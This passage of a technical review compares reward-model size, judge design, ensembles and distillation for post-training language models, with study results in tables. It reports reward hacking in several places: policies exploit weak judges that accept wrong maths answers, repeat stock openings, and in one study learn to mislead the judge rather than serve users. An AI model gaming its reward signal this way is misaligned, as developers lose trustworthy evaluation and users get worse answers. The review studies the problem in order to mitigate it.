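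Gao and colleagues found that β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed, so a larger reward model mainly delayed and weakened the decline. Bai and colleagues likewise found larger preference models more robust. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer answers when the reward model had 7 billion parameters. Answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

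More preference data also helped in the 2022 experiments, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. With 2,000 comparisons, the average validation loss was 0.686, against 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Newer pretrained models may have a lower threshold.

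Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the returns from larger datasets. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data. The best gold score that best-of-n could reach with each proxy grew roughly as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Under this rule, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about nine tenths as much as going from 3,000 to 30,000. The pattern held when about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

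Their theory also links the data to the KL limit. In a simplified model with random answer qualities, the best possible gain is proportional to

√min(K, ln M),

where K is the permitted KL divergence, leaving out a constant that reflects how well comparisons carry over between prompts. A larger K brings no further benefit once it passes the logarithm of the data. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend raising the limit with ln M, which means at most about 2.3 more nats for ten times the data. They tested only selection and reweighting of existing samples, so the rule still needs a test with a policy that actually trains.

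Gao and colleagues found that policy size had little effect on overoptimization, though they had expected the larger policy to overoptimize faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this result rests on two policy sizes, and cites another result in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter one under DPO-like methods.

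### When the judge has to spot a wrong sum

Mathematics problems have known answers, so they allow a test against the truth instead of against another model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The reward came from a chat model that judged whether a proposed solution was right, given the problem but not the correct answer.

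The table shows results for the smaller policy, which solved 33% of test problems before this training. The middle column gives the share of wrong training answers that the judge accepted at the start and late in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43%; 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 45%; 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27%; 86% | 25% |
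| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45%; 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27%; 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16%; 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28%; 76% | 30% |

Within each family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers and did less damage to the policy. None of the judges improved this policy's performance on the test problems. An exact check of the final answer did not detectably help it in such a short run either, but it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge did not change that smaller policy's accuracy. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were often fluent. In one, the policy worked out every step correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

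The table also shows that parameter count is a poor guide to a judge's reliability across model families. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting from 47% to 89% of wrong answers. Wang also asked whether being larger than the policy protects a judge. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge was 6.3 times the size of the small policy, and the 7-billion-parameter one was 4.9 times the size of the larger policy, yet the 3-billion-parameter judge began accepting many wrong answers much sooner. A judge's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones seems to matter more than its relative size, though twelve combinations of judge and policy are too few to separate the two explanations.

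### Generative judges and creative writing

Raychev and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on judge size for stories, which have no answer key. They started with 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, each pair written for the same prompt, and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on these pairs as their gold judge, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used the gold judge to label story pairs for training smaller judges, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

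There were two kinds of judge at each size. A direct judge, trained with SFT, names the better story immediately, while a reasoning judge, trained with GRPO, writes out its reasoning first. These judges supplied the preferences for online DPO on Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They compared each pair in both orders to reduce bias towards the story shown first.

The gold judge rated the policies throughout training on the Elo scale, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. Using a direct judge larger than the policy still helped. A 4-billion-parameter policy reached a highest rating of 1,488 with a 4-billion-parameter direct judge, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter one and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. With reasoning judges, the highest rating also rose with judge size up to 8 billion parameters, where it was 1,507, but it fell to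 1,451 at 14 billion. In a rough fit to all the runs with direct judges, each doubling of the judge's size is associated with an average rating 136 points higher, and each doubling of the policy's size with one 176 points higher.

Reasoning judges were more accurate than direct judges on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but training with them produced worse policies in seven of the eight settings where both were tested. The last column gives the direct judge's lead in peak rating, with a 95% interval.

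| Policy | Judge | Lead of the direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 (−134 to 49) |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 (43 to 176) |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 (−32 to 104) |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 (104 to 239) |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 (49 to 241) |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 (−67 to 143) |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 (128 to 488) |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 (158 to 573) |

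Larger policies also peaked sooner with a reasoning judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the two smallest policies were still near their best when training ended at about step 460, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter policy, the reasoning judge's rating kept rising after step 320, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These results fit the idea that a more capable policy exploits a judge's weaknesses sooner, an effect that Gao and colleagues looked for but did not find.

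The whole ranking depends on the gold judge, which is a learned model. It is a direct judge from the same Qwen3 family, so it may favor the same qualities as the smaller direct judges. When a different Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive. No people rated the stories. High ratings also didn't guarantee varied stories. In the setting where policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the direct judge's best policy began with the same line. Each setting had a single training run, so the intervals in the table reflect only the sampling of comparisons.

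### Why accuracy on a test is not enough

Lambert and Calandra argued earlier, in *The Alignment Ceiling*, that developers too readily assume a policy is improving as long as its reward goes up. Tests measure a reward model on a fixed set of answers, but during training the policy's answers change in response to the scores. Suppose one reward model gets 20% of pairs wrong at random, and another gets only 5% wrong but always favours a certain stock opening. The second is more accurate, but a policy trained on its scores will learn to repeat that opening.

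Raychev and colleagues saw a similar effect while training a single judge. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained the better policy. A developer who saves several versions of a judge and keeps the one with the highest test score may thus discard the one that would train the best policy.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found what at first looks like the opposite result about reasoning. They trained Qwen3 judges to match the scores, from 0 to 9, of a gold judge, the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b. Policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters overoptimized against every direct (non-reasoning) judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, although with larger judges this happened later and the gold scores peaked higher. With reasoning judges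 of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold scores kept rising. Test agreement with the gold judge again did not predict this difference, since it was slightly higher for the 14-billion-parameter direct judge than for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of their 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, they found that it had learned to mislead the judge instead of doing what users asked. The same outputs won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, where a different model judged them. The rising gold score therefore reflected overoptimization that the gold judge couldn't detect.

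The two studies conflict less than their main results suggest. The reasoning judges in the second study were trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before reinforcement learning. When the researchers skipped that stage and used only reinforcement learning, as Raychev and colleagues did, the gold scores fell during training, as they did with direct judges. Imitation may have passed on the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so that both judges made the same scoring errors.

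### Limits, ensembles and fresh labels

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, but its results are mixed. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it only made training settle earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. They compare its effect to early stopping, but warn that this may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their 14-billion-parameter direct judge, and none prevented overoptimization. A strong penalty can also do more harm than good. When Raychev and colleagues lowered β in online DPO from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122.

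Early stopping is simpler. In the eight settings of the creative-writing study, policies trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training, and those trained with direct judges lost 60. Stopping each run at its peak would have avoided this loss. But a developer can't tell from the reward when a policy has peaked, so they need a separate measure of quality, such as regular human comparisons.

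An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, assuming that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models give one answer 1.0, 0.9 and −0.5, and another 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The first answer has the higher average, but the second wins if only the lowest score counts. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this worst-case rule and another that subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the average. Neither rule led to overoptimization in best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, while plain averaging did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, both rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. The reward models in the main plots had only 44 million parameters.

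Three separate reward models take three times the memory of one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gives one 1.3-billion-parameter model three output layers, each of which produces its own score. A policy of the same size trained with this model reached about the same gold score as one trained with three full models. But models that share most of their parameters may share more of their errors, and an ensemble can't detect a mistake that all its members make.

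Fresh labels address the cause more directly because they train the reward model on the answers that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that dividing training into k equal stretches, and refitting the reward model before each, would raise the gold score at distance d by β · d · ln k. In the invented example above, four stretches would add about 1.1 at d = 4, nearly doubling the gain of 1.3. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same after each refit and that the distances add up, and the study did not test it experimentally.

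*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method for updating the reward model without new labels. R2M gives the reward model the policy's internal state as an extra input and adjusts a small part of it after every training step, using the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest as a preference pair. Adding R2M to GRPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 29.5% to 35.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 22.7% to 25.8% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. In related runs, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences rose from 72.3% to over 77%. But because the new pairs come from the reward model's own scores, R2M can reinforce an existing mistake. Huang and colleagues also did not use a gold judge to check whether quality still declined later in training.

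### What to spend on the judge

If only the quality of the final model matters, a team dividing about 12 billion parameters between a policy and a judge should give the policy the larger share. In the creative-writing study, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter direct judge averaged 1,645 over its five best checkpoints, compared with 1,513 when the sizes were reversed.

But the policy runs every time someone uses the model, while the judge runs only during training. The 4-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge peaked at 1,719, almost level with the 1,736 of the 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge, and it needs much less compute to run after training. A team that has already chosen the size of its deployed model should therefore use a judge at least as large, and two or three times as large if the hardware allows. A frozen judge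 needs less memory per parameter than a policy in training, so a large judge adds less to the hardware requirements than the combined parameter count suggests. These ratios are only a starting point, because the evidence comes from single runs on one task.

A reasoning judge is a poor choice on a small budget. Liu and colleagues used 32 graphics processors to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge, and the resulting scores proved misleading.

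Even a large reward model needs to be tested on the team's task. The team can take two or three existing reward models from different families, train the policy briefly with each, and have people compare the results. This costs less than building a new reward model and tests how well each one trains the policy, which a benchmark can't do. If none of them suits the task, the team should collect a few thousand careful comparisons on its own prompts before trying to collect hundreds of thousands, because returns diminish quickly.

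Part of the labelling budget should go to checking the policy during training. About 400 human comparisons between the current policy and an earlier checkpoint measure a win rate to within 5 percentage points, enough to notice a serious decline. The labellers should also read a few dozen answers to different prompts side by side, to catch repeated openings and templates.

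## Copying a larger model instead of using reinforcement learning

A team that can run a large model as a judge can also use it as a teacher. In distillation, a smaller student model learns from the teacher's text or token probabilities. Distillation requires no reward model or answer checker, and has become the main alternative to reinforcement learning for mid-sized models.

### Finished answers and scores for every token

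The simplest form of distillation is SFT on the teacher's answers. Researchers call it off-policy because the training text comes from a model other than the student. If developers can access the teacher's probabilities, they can also train the student to match the teacher's whole distribution over the next token, not just the token it chose.

Off-policy training covers only the situations that the teacher gets into. A teacher that knows about Mars hardly ever writes "Mars has three moons", so the student doesn't learn how to recover after starting that way. Long answers make this worse. If one in a thousand of the student's tokens is something the teacher wouldn't write, about 18% of its 200-token answers contain at least one such token, and so do nearly all of its 10,000-token answers.

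On-policy distillation avoids the problem by having the student write the training text:

1. The student answers a prompt, and the software records the probability it gave to each token.
2. The teacher processes the same text in a single pass, which gives the teacher's probability for each of those tokens.
3. The software subtracts the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the teacher's. The result is the token's advantage.
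4. The optimizer updates the student as in reinforcement learning.

With π for the student and π_T for the teacher, the loss at token t is

E[ln π(y_t | x, y_<t) − ln π_T(y_t | x, y_<t)],

where y_<t stands for the tokens before t, and the average is over answers that the student wrote. This is a KL divergence, the same quantity that RLHF uses as a penalty, with the teacher in place of the reference model. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company published in October 2025, points out that software with a KL penalty needs only a one-line change to use this loss.

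Suppose the student has written "Mars has" and gives "three" a probability of 0.6 as the next word, while the teacher gives it 0.01. If the student writes "three", that word gets an advantage of ln(0.01/0.6), or −4.1. If both models then give "moons" a probability of 0.9, its advantage is 0, whereas GRPO would give both words the same negative advantage.

A reward for right or wrong answers carries at most one bit of information, however long the answer is. If the student is right 5% of the time, the average is about 0.3 bits. The teacher scores each token separately, so longer answers provide more feedback, and the student can learn even when all its answers to a question are wrong. Thinking Machines compares reinforcement learning to playing chess and hearing only who won, off-policy distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions that a beginner never reaches, and on-policy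 distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves.

These scores measure agreement with the teacher, not correctness. In one example, a 4-billion-parameter student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalised the words that began each misleading step, but not the wrong final answer, because it was predictable from the preceding text. In *SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens*, a post on a personal research blog, nrehiew raises a related objection about models that act as their own teachers, arguing that some heavily penalised tokens may differ only in style. In that case, the scores are plentiful but noisier and more biased than a check of the final answer.

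### DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter comparison

The best-known comparison is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes R1, a very large reasoning model from the company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science. It also produced a distilled Qwen model of the same size, using SFT on 800,000 examples generated with R1. The table gives accuracy in percent.

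| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test, by almost 26 points on AIME. But R1, the teacher, learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't count that training, so the result applies to teams that already have a teacher model.

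The 32-billion-parameter model is also larger than mid-sized. The distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored 28.9%, 55.5% and 69.7% on AIME 2024. The nearest comparison trained with reinforcement learning is Qwen2-Math-7B, an older model that reached 22.3% after about 10,000 updates. DeepSeek's first attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter base model did not meaningfully improve its AIME results, and the model began to repeat itself as its answers grew longer. Qwen2-Math probably did better because it was already specialised in mathematics before reinforcement learning.

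*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper on ways to stop others from copying a model, reports the opposite ranking. In its tests, reinforcement learning beat distillation on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and again at 32 billion. Some of the distillation runs used only about 1,000 questions, so distillation's advantage may depend on having a lot of good teaching text.

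### The Qwen3 comparison and its replication

The comparison in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) is closer to what a small team would do. The Qwen developers took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through off-policy distillation and trained it further in two ways, using only mathematics and programming questions. The numbers in brackets are pass@64.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
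|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% (90.0%) | 42.8% (83.3%) | 42.0% | not given |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% (90.0%) | 55.5% (83.3%) | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% (93.3%) | 65.5% (86.7%) | 60.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU hours. The developers also conclude that distillation widened the range of problems the model could solve, because pass@64 rose only with distillation. The evidence for this is weak, since the rise amounts to one more solved problem in each competition.

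Thinking Machines repeated the distillation half of this experiment. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which brought AIME 2024 accuracy to 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% with more SFT would take about 2 million prompts and 9 times as much computation, or 30 times as much if it also had to generate the teacher's answers.

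These ratios rest partly on estimates. The researchers extrapolated the compute for SFT from a fitted trend. They did not run reinforcement learning for this comparison, but took the Qwen developers' GPU hours and judged them roughly equal to the compute for the 2 million prompts. The compute estimate also assumes a 32-billion-parameter teacher, but the researchers used Qwen3-8B, another 8-billion-parameter model, because it did slightly better.

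A second experiment measured the value of token-by-token scores more cleanly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then used the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 updates, whereas reinforcement learning had taken 70. Distillation also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches, so it used 50 to 100 times less computation overall. In another run, the copy came close to the teacher's AIME score after being trained on 5,120 sampled answers to a single mathematics problem.

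The teacher and student were the same size, so model size can't explain this result. But someone had already paid to train the teacher with reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines argues that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for a good strategy, and that distillation skips the search by copying the strategy the teacher learned. If that is right, distillation saves money for later teams but not for the first team to train a model for a new task.

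### Access, errors and style

A suitable teacher may not exist for a rare language or a specialised subject, and developers need permission to copy one that does. Many companies that sell access to closed models forbid customers to train competing models on the output. Open models with permissive licences avoid this problem, such as Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral's Ministral 3, which both use the Apache 2.0 licence. On-policy distillation also requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and a service that returns only finished answers doesn't provide them. The simplest form of the method requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

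A higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a model will be a useful teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation succeeds only when the two models reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities the student didn't encounter in its own training. Training can also be unstable. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter student learning logic puzzles from an 8-billion-parameter teacher improved at first, then collapsed midway through training and never caught up with the teacher.

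A student model copies its teacher's mistakes as readily as its correct answers, and style can be easier to copy than knowledge. Thinking Machines cites earlier work in which students learned a teacher's confident style but not its factual accuracy. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes a family of models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, reports that adding long reasoning examples to the chat models' training data raised their science and mathematics scores. But the models also began to write internal monologues, express doubt and backtrack in ways the paper describes as unnatural for a chat assistant.

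### When long reasoning is too much for a small student

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether small student models learn more from long reasoning and larger teachers in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They fine-tuned ten instruction-tuned models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison used long, reflective solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and short ones from an ordinary chat model of the same size. The other used solutions from chat models with 72 and 3 billion parameters. The table shows each student's average score on five mathematics tests.

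| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |
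| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, while larger ones, including two above 14 billion that the table leaves out, did better with long solutions. Larger teachers start to help at a smaller student size than the paper's summary suggests, since both 3-billion-parameter students scored slightly higher with the larger teacher. Two of the five tests have only 30 and 40 problems, so a difference of half a point in the average can come from a single problem. The evidence is strongest for students with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters learning from long solutions.

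Li and colleagues suspect that small student models lack the mathematical knowledge to learn from the long solutions. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics showed a smaller gap than the general model of the same size, which supports this explanation. Training on long solutions most changed the rank of stylistic tokens such as "wait" and "but". The students had learned the style of careful reasoning, which doesn't help if they can't do the steps.

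The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did better when trained on a mix of long and short solutions than on either kind alone, averaging 45.9 with one long solution for every four short ones. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites newer work with similar conclusions, including a finding that small student models get much worse after training on even a little long reasoning data.

Yet DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model learned from R1's long reasoning and scored 83.9% on MATH-500. It was trained on about a hundred times as many examples as the students in this experiment. Very small models may therefore be able to learn long reasoning, but only from far more data than a small team is likely to have.

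Training a model to match a larger model's token probabilities may be another remedy. *Ministral 3* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning text made its 3-billion-parameter model verbose and often caused it to repeat itself endlessly. Training it to match a larger model's probabilities reduced the verbosity and made the later reinforcement learning more stable.

### Combined recipes in 2026

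Most developers of small and mid-sized models don't choose between the two methods. The Ministral models begin as cut-down versions of a 24-billion-parameter model and recover their abilities by learning from its token probabilities. The reasoning versions then go through four stages:

1. SFT on reasoning examples.
2. GRPO on mathematics, programming and visual problems.
3. GRPO on general requests, where a language model checks each answer against a list of criteria and the reward is the share that the answer meets.
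4. Online DPO with a reward model.

The chat versions skip the GRPO stages and instead learn from the token probabilities of Mistral Medium 3, a stronger model, before going through online DPO. The developers found that a teacher tuned to human preferences always produced a substantially better student than a teacher with only SFT, even after the student's own preference training. A small model can thus get some of the benefit of a learned reward through its teacher.

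Google gives fewer details about Gemma 4. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a post-training approach similar to Gemma 3's, plus a mode in which the model reasons before answering. In *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Hugging Face notes that Gemma 3 relied on distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher and infers that Gemma 4 does too. The smallest Gemma 4, with 2.3 billion effective parameters, roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but its design and use of reasoning also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to distillation alone.

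Developers of much larger models also use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models. According to Hugging Face, the teams behind DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and Nemotron 3 Ultra use reinforcement learning to train separate specialists, for example in mathematics and programming, and then distil them all into one student. The specialists are usually the same size as the student. Merging them this way avoids the forgetting that training one model on each subject in turn often causes.

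An earlier version of a model can also teach a later one. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on company documents mixed with general chat. Its score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score on IFEval fell from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then used on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which raised the IFEval score to 83% and the company score to 41%. This method can repair forgetting with little compute and without access to the original training data.

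### What reinforcement learning adds after distillation

Reinforcement learning can still add a lot to a distilled model. In the Qwen3 comparison, it raised AIME 2024 accuracy by 12.6 points, though on-policy distillation added 19.4. The gains can also be much smaller. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO after SFT raised a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average on four mathematics competitions only from 11.5% to 11.9%. However, its answers became 22% shorter and the share in the correct format rose from 64% to 88%, changes that a user would notice. Using the model as its own teacher after the same SFT stage lowered the average to 1.6%.

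Online DPO after GRPO substantially improved the scores of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Ministral reasoning models on public chat tests, but made no significant difference to those of the 3-billion-parameter model. Mistral still released the DPO version of that model because it had done better in the company's own human evaluations.

Reinforcement learning also does not inherently limit the student to the teacher's level. The distillation loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so it does not reward the student for doing better. A reward for correct answers continues to favour improvement as long as the student sometimes succeeds. Developers can combine both signals in a single run. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes training software that adds a teacher's scores to a GRPO or PPO objective.

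Modified forms of distillation can also produce a student that outperforms its teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* proposes a variant called OPRD. With it, the 0.6-billion-parameter student beat its teacher's score of 64.5% on the logic puzzles. On AIME 2024, OPRD raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score from 10% to over 41% in 150 updates, while GRPO alone reached about 25% in the same number of updates and 35% after 240. The AIME teacher was an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained with GRPO, so here too the student learned from the results of earlier reinforcement learning.
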